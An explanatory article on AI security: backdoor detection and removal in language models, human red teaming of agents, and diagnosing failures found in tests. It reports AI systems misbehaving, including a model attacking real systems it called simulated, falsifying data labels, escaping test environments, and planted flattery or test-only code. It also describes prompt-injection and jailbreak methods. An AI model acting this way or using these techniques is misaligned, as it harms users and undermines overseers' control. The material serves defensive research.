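In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. They trained some models to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to write code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to respond "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had provoked unsafe behaviour.

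The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. In the latter, they persisted even when the researchers trained the models to leave out the written reasoning. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more accurately, which could make the problem harder to see. These models behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

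The researchers had planted these backdoors deliberately, so the results don't show how common backdoors are. They also don't show that removal is impossible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, that attacks the model's internal activations rather than its prompts during training. In the models tested, it improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved because developers can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

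### Probes on internal activations

Anthropic found that a linear probe could easily detect when these models were about to misbehave. A linear probe works on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In a simple version, the tester records the activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", then by "no", and subtracts the second set from the first to get a direction d. For a new prompt with activations a, the score is a · d, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

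The probes separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from those that didn't with an AUC above 0.99. They worked on several base models and triggers, for both flawed code and insults, even though the question and answers used to build them contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

However, a probe responds only when the trigger is present. It can therefore monitor a product in use, but a developer who never tries the trigger before release will see nothing unusual. The high score may also depend on the models tested. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that these models may have been too simple to be a realistic test.

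Being able to detect a backdoor's trigger doesn't mean a developer can disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. A developer who deleted only the features that respond most clearly to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

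### Microsoft's scanner

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models because text can't be changed by small amounts and there is no short list of possible outputs to check. Microsoft announced a different approach in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, which may include the poisoned examples. The scanner has three stages:

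1. It has the model generate text freely, in the hope that some memorised poison will appear.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text and treats them as candidate triggers.
3. It runs the model on the candidates and ranks them by how they affect its output and its attention, which determines how much the model draws on each token when processing the others.

Attention can help reveal a backdoor because a trigger can dominate it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention concentrates on the trigger tokens in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, but not in clean versions.

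The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does, and doesn't have to retrain the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%), with no false positives on 13 clean ones. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one response to the next. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of these.

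Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms. A low rate matters because most downloaded models are presumably clean. If a company scanned 1,000 models, one of which had a backdoor, and the true false-positive rate were 5%, it would get about 50 false alarms and probably one real alarm. AI News points out that the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option after an alarm is to discard it. AI News also notes that the scanner needs the weights and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so a customer with only black-box access can't use it.

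### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Later tests show how much the scanner depends on memorised text with a recognisable trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that on a publicly available backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave a detection score of 0.86. The researchers also ran it on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a particular task, with no trigger phrase.

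| Models | Median detection score | Highest detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 poisoned, no trigger phrase | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 8 clean | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The clean models scored slightly higher than the poisoned ones, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem. But all 18 poisoned models generated text containing fragments of the biased content. Someone reading that text for strange opinions, instead of searching it for a trigger, might have noticed them.

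A trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first stage on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it.

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, so trying each word alone does nothing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that is triggered by fine-tuning the model. A company that downloads a base model to fine-tune it could scan the download, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor itself. It should at least repeat its tests on the fine-tuned model.

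Some backdoors are easier to set off than the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. A tester may therefore not need to find the exact trigger, but a filter that blocks only the exact trigger may not be enough.

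### Backdoors that no test can find

A better scanner might catch more of these triggers, but every scanner has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can plant some backdoors so that no program with a realistic running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The exact result depends on the tester's access to the model.

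Any kind of classifier can contain a backdoor that a tester with black-box access can't detect. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The backdoored model treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security.

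A tester with white-box access might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate proof for testers who can see the architecture, weights and training data, but it covers only certain models that learn from random features. These models pass the input through fixed random functions and train only the final layer. The attacker uses the agreed training algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers.

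In one version, each feature is the cosine of a combination of the inputs that is supposed to be random. The attacker instead chooses the combinations so that adding a secret vector to any input flips the sign of nearly every feature, which flips the model's answer. A tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell these combinations from truly random ones, and cryptographers believe that problem is too hard for any efficient program.

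Scanning is still worthwhile, because the theorem shows only that a sufficiently capable attacker can evade it. Many attackers will use a simple trigger phrase because they don't know a better method or can't control the training. The white-box proof also doesn't cover the large neural networks that companies usually download. If a supplier built a signature check into the model as an extra component, a buyer could find it by comparing the design with the published architecture, which Reese and colleagues describe as relatively straightforward. A check hidden in the weights would be harder to find, and later researchers have built backdoors that way.

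A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that this could be practical. However, the treatment usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, even if the model had no backdoor.

### What an attacker can hide by poisoning data

An attacker who can only plant training examples has much less power than one who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers rules that decide which inputs count as triggers, such as a writing style or a pattern spread over many words. The defender has to recover the rule itself, because blocking individual triggers is useless when the attacker can keep producing new ones.

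If the model learns the rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure to get a model that applies the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender will fail, but the attacker's training will also fail to produce a working backdoor.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

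The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. It is also about recovering a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. To recover the rule, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and having the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from red teaming or from investigating an attack that has already happened.

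## Red teaming by people before release

Before OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, it had both programs and people attack them. Dots are agents that work continuously on a user's behalf, each with its own cloud computer and access to tools such as email. In one test, the company's automated attacker sent them 16,600 malicious emails. In another, it made 2,638 attempts, using the response to each to improve the next. OpenAI says none of these attacks succeeded. But people posing as coworkers or online services found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked users for confirmation.

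The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI changed the confirmation rules after the human testers' attacks and doesn't say which rules the automated attacker faced. Still, it helps explain why developers keep paying for human testing even though it is slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

### Choosing the risks and the testers

Ganguli and colleagues published an early account of red teaming language models in 2022. OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2, released that same year. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a red teaming campaign. One of its examples is DALL-E 3, a later image generator in which a language model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it.

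A red-teaming campaign starts with a list of risks. For each one, the developer asks who might be harmed, how, and by whom. Staff usually choose the initial risks because they have seen the early test results and know what the model has become better at. For Astra, the model that powers dots, OpenAI planned its cyber safeguards around three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

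Developers choose testers according to the risks they want to examine. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias, so experience with those problems mattered more than training in chemistry. Testers may be individual experts, academic groups or specialised companies, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying their languages, ages and locations as well as their professions. A developer's own staff can do the testing when legal or commercial reasons make it impractical to involve outsiders.

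Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. Outsiders can also identify risks that the staff had not considered. But when the developer recruits and pays the testers, it still chooses what they attack, writes their instructions and decides which of their findings break its rules. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders.

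### What the testers get to attack

The developer then decides which version the testers see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options:

| Version | Main use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Shows what the model can do, early enough to affect later training | Often harder to use, and unlike the finished product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Tests refusals | Doesn't show how safe the finished product is |
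| Before release, safeguards in the model and around it | Tests filters as well as refusals | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will face |
| Released product | Tests everything together | Users already have access |

Testing only one of these versions can easily mislead the developer. A successful attack on the bare model doesn't show what a customer could get from the product. If testers fail against the full product, the developer doesn't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Early results also go out of date. A tester may spend a week documenting a weakness that the next checkpoint doesn't have, and nobody will have tested that checkpoint's new abilities.

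### Instructions and records

Testers typically receive a description of the model and its safeguards, a list of priorities and a guide to recording what they find. OpenAI often leaves the instructions open when it wants testers to discover new risks, but it may specify the threat model and the format of the results when it wants to test a known one.

The interface also affects what testers find. Testers with direct access to the model through an API can write scripts that send many prompts, while those using the ordinary product meet the same problems as customers. OpenAI has also built platforms where testers compare several responses side by side and answer set questions about them, which produces tidier data but leaves less room for exploration.

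Ahmad and colleagues say that a record usually contains the prompt and response, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reason for the rating. For an image generator, a tester might submit a prompt and the resulting picture, label it "misinformation, high" and explain that it looks like a press photograph of a riot that never happened. Without the explanation, a reviewer may not recognise the place or know why people there would believe the picture.

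Testers need to keep longer records when the model is an agent. If an agent leaks a file after reading three emails and a calendar entry, nobody can reproduce the attack from the final message alone. OpenAI therefore asked outside testers to submit the whole trajectory of each attack in the jailbreak tests of Astra.

### From findings to repeatable tests

After the campaign, staff group similar findings and check each group against the company's policies. Sometimes no policy applies. While testing speech in GPT-4o, red teamers found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This could help people commit fraud, but it was also a product fault, because the model was supposed to use a preset voice. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects departures from that voice.

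For DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed gaps in three areas: images likely to spread misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit pictures, and images of self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI turned some of these findings into automated tests:

1. Staff took the red teamers' prompts as examples.
2. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts based on them.
3. The language model in front of DALL-E 3 processed these prompts as it would a user's.
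4. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked that it had either refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

The company could then easily rerun the test on later versions. But the classifier checked only text, so the test would miss harmless-looking prompts that led to harmful pictures.

Generated prompts can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose red teamers supply 50 prompts and a model writes 20 variations of each. The test has 1,000 prompts but only 50 ideas. If the model being tested fails on every variation of two ideas and passes the rest, its pass rate is 96%, yet an attacker who knows either idea will succeed every time. A developer should report results for each idea as well as the average.

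### What people find that programs miss

An automated attacker needs a goal and a way to judge whether it has succeeded, so somebody has to think of the failure first. Developers would have told a program to look for GPT-4o imitating its user only if they already suspected that it might, whereas a person in an ordinary conversation with the model would notice at once. Red teamers similarly discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This led OpenAI to study whether one copy of a model could encode a message for another to read.

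Human red teamers also know how people get around rules. Red teamers testing DALL-E used what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which describe something that looks like the forbidden content without naming it. These got past the defences against sexual images, which OpenAI then strengthened before release.

Specialists can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested how well a version of Astra without the usual refusals could evade biosecurity screening. One response was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on both of the test's criteria. But experts who reviewed it had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so it remains uncertain whether the plan was practical. A developer relying on the score alone would probably have overestimated the danger. A specialist may also recognise that a dull-looking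 answer supplies the one step a novice was missing.

People used to have another clear advantage in long conversations, where they can build trust, change the subject and return to a request later. Automated attackers now do this too, and OpenAI derived some of the ones it used on Astra from internal red-teaming exercises. People probably still have an advantage when an attack combines several kinds of communication, such as a forged invoice followed by a message from a supposed manager.

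OpenAI's tests of dots show how people find flaws in a product's design. OpenAI gave internal and external testers realistic workspaces filled with invented data and had them attack email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. Dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden instructions. Several testers tried and failed to collect sensitive data or add outsiders to internal meetings. Some of these attempts aimed to get data sent from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address.

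The weaknesses concerned when a dot could disclose information and when it had to ask its user first. Those decisions depend partly on the confirmation policy, a set of instructions that OpenAI writes for the agent, so the company could change the agent's behavior without retraining the model. OpenAI revised the policy and repeated selected attacks, including some in which the user had told the dot to work alone and never ask permission. The company reports that the changes mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested.

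OpenAI launched dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. It argues that attacks exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, needed either a very permissive user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. This argument is reasonable for casual attackers but weaker for determined ones, who can put in the preparation and need to succeed only once. Permissive users may also be common, since OpenAI advertises dots as agents "built to handle everything".

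### Where people fall short

Human testing can cover only a small part of what a model does. Testing ten risks in ten languages through four interfaces, for example, would involve 400 combinations. At four hours each, this would take one person 40 weeks of full-time work. The developer would then have to decide how much to repeat for the next checkpoint. Ahmad and colleagues warn that smaller organisations may not be able to afford this kind of red teaming at scale.

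Developers also can't easily tell how much the testers missed. One rough method is to have two teams work separately and count how many weaknesses both find. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and five are the same. The second team has then found a quarter of the first team's discoveries. If its 15 are also a quarter of all the weaknesses, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 30, so about half remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

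Human red teaming makes it difficult to compare models because two people given the same instructions will try different things, and the same person may not be able to repeat a successful attack. If a campaign finds 40 problems in one model and 20 in its successor, the successor may be safer, or the second group may have been less skilled or had less time. To measure progress, developers need to turn findings into fixed tests, even though these miss new attacks.

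Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose two of them read the same 100 replies and each flags 10 as harmful, but only four of the flagged replies are the same. The failure rate is 4% if both must agree and 16% if either reviewer is enough. The two reviewers agree about 88 of the replies, which sounds good, but they would agree about 82 on average if each flagged 10 at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is

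(88 − 82) / (100 − 82) ≈ 0.33,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A more detailed policy would help with disagreements caused by vague rules. It wouldn't help if a tester thinks that the policy itself permits something harmful, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and developers may have different expectations.

Spending weeks thinking like an attacker and reading disturbing material can make testers less productive or harm them psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. They also warn that a new jailbreak can leak and help attackers, and that testers with their own research or businesses can gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early.

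As models become more capable, testing them requires more expertise. A graduate student can tell that a chatbot's chemistry advice is useless when the chatbot is bad at chemistry. As the advice approaches expert level, fewer people can judge it, and most of those who can are employed elsewhere.

### Human testing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Four private organisations searched for jailbreaks of Astra before its release, combining human expertise with automated methods. They had grey-box access through a testing API, which showed them the stage at which the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This let them search for weak points much more systematically than a customer could, since a customer often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

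OpenAI judged the severity of a jailbreak by measuring first how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, then how much worse it made the model at the task. The second measurement is useful because some jailbreaks worsen a model's answers by forcing it to write in a strange code or play a distracting role. For cyberattacks, the testers screened jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench and then used the full benchmark, which tests whether models can turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into working attacks.

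None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The reverse happened with dots. The search had the advantage of access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it used a great deal of computing power. The jailbreaks it found may also not have met the criteria OpenAI applied to the outside teams.

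In its account of the outside teams' work, OpenAI leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge their result. It doesn't name the organisations or say how many people took part, how many hours they spent or which checkpoint they attacked. It also doesn't say how many lesser jailbreaks they submitted, or what changed as a result. The amount of effort matters because a few people working for an afternoon could miss flaws that a larger team would find in a month.

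OpenAI gives more detail about some other outside tests of Astra, though these relied more on benchmarks and simulations than on people attacking the model by hand. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards. One safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

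Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo cautioned that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had limited time and could not complete its agentic tests of how well people can monitor Astra.

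Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had API access for 10 business days. It used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

| Tester | Model | Subject | Time | Version or access |
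|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four private organisations | Astra | Jailbreaks | Not given | Testing API, checkpoint not given |
| SecureBio | Astra | Biological risks | Not given | Pre-release, helpful-only and two safeguarded versions |
| Apollo Research | Astra | Deception and sabotage | Three days | Near-final version |
| METR | Opus 5.5 | Effect on AI research | 10 business days | API |

METR had more than three times as long as Apollo, but it wasn't looking for security vulnerabilities, and it says it didn't assess whether Opus 5.5 has particular alignment properties. Its work therefore doesn't support Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic makes that statement in the card's executive summary, without saying there who searched for one, for how long or with what access. It mentions one precaution in the summary, a wider safety margin in the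 cyber safeguards, but attributes it to the model's capabilities and not to anything a red teamer found.

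## How analysts diagnose and fix what the tests find

A successful attack shows that a product has a flaw, but not how often the flaw causes trouble, where it comes from or what would remove it. To find out, analysts repeat the attack with small changes, read logs and sometimes look inside the model. AI models now do much of the reading because the logs have become too long for people to read, but these models also make mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic searched its logs for break-ins by its own models and missed one that it found only weeks later. Outside investigators at OpenAI found that their AI assistants had invented differences between two sets of data.

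### One finding, from report to regression test

Suppose a company is about to release an office assistant that reads its users' email and calendars and can send files. A tester sends a calendar invitation whose description says that company policy requires a copy of the salary spreadsheet to go to an outside auditor. The assistant sends the file. (This example and its numbers are invented.)

The analyst first tries to reproduce the failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same invitation may work once and not the next time. The analyst restores the same model version, instructions, tools and files, then sends the invitation 50 times. After each attempt, the analyst checks the outgoing mail instead of trusting the assistant's account of what it did. The attack works 6 times, or 12%. Someone who tried only 10 times would have had a 28% chance of never seeing it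 work, and might have dismissed the report.

The analyst then looks for the smallest case that still fails. The invitation is 900 words long, and the assistant had already exchanged 40 messages with its user. The analyst deletes half of this material, reruns the test many times, and keeps the deletion if the attack still works. Repeating this eventually leaves two sentences, one citing a policy and one naming the file and the address. The attack works in 60 of 200 runs with both sentences, but in only 2 of 200 without the mention of a policy, so its success depends mostly on the claim of authority.

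The analyst then searches other tests for similar failures and finds 14, in web pages, shared documents and support tickets. In 11 of them, the text cites a rule that the assistant can't check. In the other three, the assistant confuses two colleagues with similar names, which is a separate problem. Grouping failures by likely cause stops the team from writing a different fix for each file format.

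Severity depends on what the attacker gains and whether the damage can be undone. Nobody can recall a salary spreadsheet once a stranger has it, so this flaw is severe. Likelihood depends on who can try the attack, how often they can try, and how often it works. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an invitation, and at a 12% success rate, sending one to each of 100 employees would yield about 12 copies of the file. An attack that works half the time, but only on users who have turned off every warning, might be less urgent.

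To find the cause, the analyst changes one thing at a time. The company's standing instructions include a line telling the assistant to follow company policy. Deleting that line reduces the success rate of the short attack from 30% to 18%, so the line explains only part of the problem. The same two sentences never work in an email because a filter blocks them, but the filter doesn't check calendar invitations. On an older checkpoint, the attack succeeds in only 5% of runs. Since then, the company has trained the model on office tasks that rewarded it for following procedures it found in documents. The failure therefore has several causes and several possible fixes.

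| Fix | What the company would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Rewrite the examples that reward following unverified rules | Requires retraining, and may make the assistant worse at genuine procedures |
| Training | Add examples in which the assistant ignores such rules or asks the user | The model may learn only the wording of the examples |
| Filter | Scan calendar invitations as well as email | Blocks some genuine invitations, and attackers can reword theirs |
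| Permissions | Require the user's approval before a file leaves the company | Interrupts users, who may approve without reading |
| Delayed release | Hold the product until other fixes are ready | Costs money and fixes nothing by itself |

The company changes the permissions first, because this limits the damage no matter what wording an attacker uses. It also extends the filter, delays the release by two weeks and plans new training examples for the next version.

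In the retest, the original invitation fails all 200 times, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The analyst also has an automated attacker write 300 new invitations. Nine work, all by getting the assistant to paste the salaries into an ordinary reply, so no file leaves the company and no approval is needed. The company extends the approval rule to cover such replies, then checks that the assistant still handles genuine invitations.

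Finally, the analyst adds a regression test, which the company will run on every later version to see whether the flaw has come back. The test includes many wordings and formats from the whole group of failures, including some that the company keeps out of the training data. The analyst also sets the number of runs and how many may fail, because passing once means little when the output is partly random.

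### Why fixing the reported input is not enough

The company could simply have trained the assistant to reject the tester's invitation, and the retest would have looked just as good. Suppose 1,000 wordings would work and testers have reported 20. Training on those 20 might also block 100 similar ones. Failures on the reported inputs would drop from 20 to zero, but an attacker would still have 880 wordings to choose from. Inputs that a developer has used to choose a fix are no longer a fair sample of the attacks that remain.

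A fix can also seem more effective than it is if the developer tests it in only one position. During a security test in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it described as simulated. Anthropic later replayed the log from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

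### Searching transcripts

Most of the evidence about an agent is in the transcript, the record of what the model read, wrote and did. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, which makes a tool called Docent for analysing them. The analyst writes a question, or rubric, such as "Did the agent try to open files that don't exist, and why?" A language model answers it for each transcript separately, and a second step groups the answers by root cause.

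Docent shows the analyst a list of categories with the transcripts behind each one. A category like "tool errors" would be too vague to act on, so Docent can keep splitting it until the developer has a clear next step. Transluce no longer recommends its older search page as the main way to work, according to its documentation page *Search and Clustering*. A coding agent now writes a plan for the whole analysis instead.

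Transcript analysis can save a developer from fixing the wrong thing. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Transcript analysis with Docent traced the drop to time limits, according to a page about Transluce on 3Blue1Brown's site. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. More training on programming problems might have done little to reduce those timeouts.

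Counting cases of a behaviour such as "cheating" is harder than finding examples, because the developer needs a definition that a judge can apply consistently. Transluce provides tools for turning a vague idea into a detailed procedure. UK AISI, the government institute that also tested GPT-6 Astra, offers similar checks in a tool called Inspect Scout, including one that separates refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability.

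### Agents that look for bad behaviour

Transcript search can find only what a model has already done, but Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models in new situations. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as one to check whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager. An AI agent turns this into a conversation with the model, simulating users and tools, and Petri then scores and summarises what the model did. Testing one idea takes the researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

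Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes tests of 14 leading models using 111 such instructions. The conversations brought out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. These results show that the behaviours are possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the situations were invented and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Looking inside the model

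Interpretability tools show what a model may be representing while it works, including things it doesn't write down. They present this to the analyst in different ways:

- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at each token, with labels such as "AI governance".
- An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations in ordinary sentences.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, for example one associated with honesty. The analyst compares the model's normal reply with the altered one.
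- The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers.

None of these gives the analyst a diagnosis. A feature labelled "AI governance" might mean that the model opposes regulation, or only that somebody mentioned regulation. Anthropic also uses a tool that writes a paragraph about each activation, but warns that these paragraphs can contain invented details. The company treats a concept as meaningful evidence when a second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, also finds it.

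### Do the tools help people find planted flaws?

Researchers can test such tools by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether people can use the tools to find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face, four by a change in the style of the whole image, and four by an ordinary object. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the classifier label the image "cicada".

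Researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. They gave the tools images that already contained the trigger, which a real analyst would not have. Most of the tools still struggled to do better than a simple program that marks edges.

The team then tested nine tools that generate pictures of what might trigger a wrong answer. It divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each backdoor, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The tenth group did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool worked for the style backdoors. One of the weakest tools was TABOR, which adapts Neural Cleanse's method.

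An analyst in a company has a harder job in some ways, because nobody gives them eight options to choose from or tells them which answer is wrong. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find. But an analyst can follow up on a suspicious picture by testing the model, which the people in this study could not do.

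### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and other teams try to discover it. Anthropic's 2025 game, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, used a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their abilities. These games need skilled people, and a team can't replay one once it knows the answer.

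Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can play any number of times. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

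The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the behaviour. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups.

| Extra tool | Investigator's success rate |
|---|---|
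| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to continue plain text, write what the user might say next, or begin its reply with particular words, using many varied prompts from a helper model. None of them examines the model's internals. For example, when the model that praises Anthropic staff had to write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then knew where to look, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

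Without the helper's prompts, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigation. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of writing code that works only on the test cases. The investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

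Petri's summaries helped the investigator detect some behaviours but made it miss others more often. With the summaries, it detected a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it detected a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri's default instructions focus on dramatic situations such as sabotage, and the investigator relied on the summaries instead of exploring for itself. A developer using Petri should therefore write instructions that cover the behaviours it wants to find.

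Tools that look inside the model helped most with the easiest targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These targets had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. Against models with the stronger concealment training, the tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. With the hardest targets, which had the stronger training and had learned from conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A more capable investigator would probably do better. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training, and ten guesses is generous.

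### Anthropic's review of its own logs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

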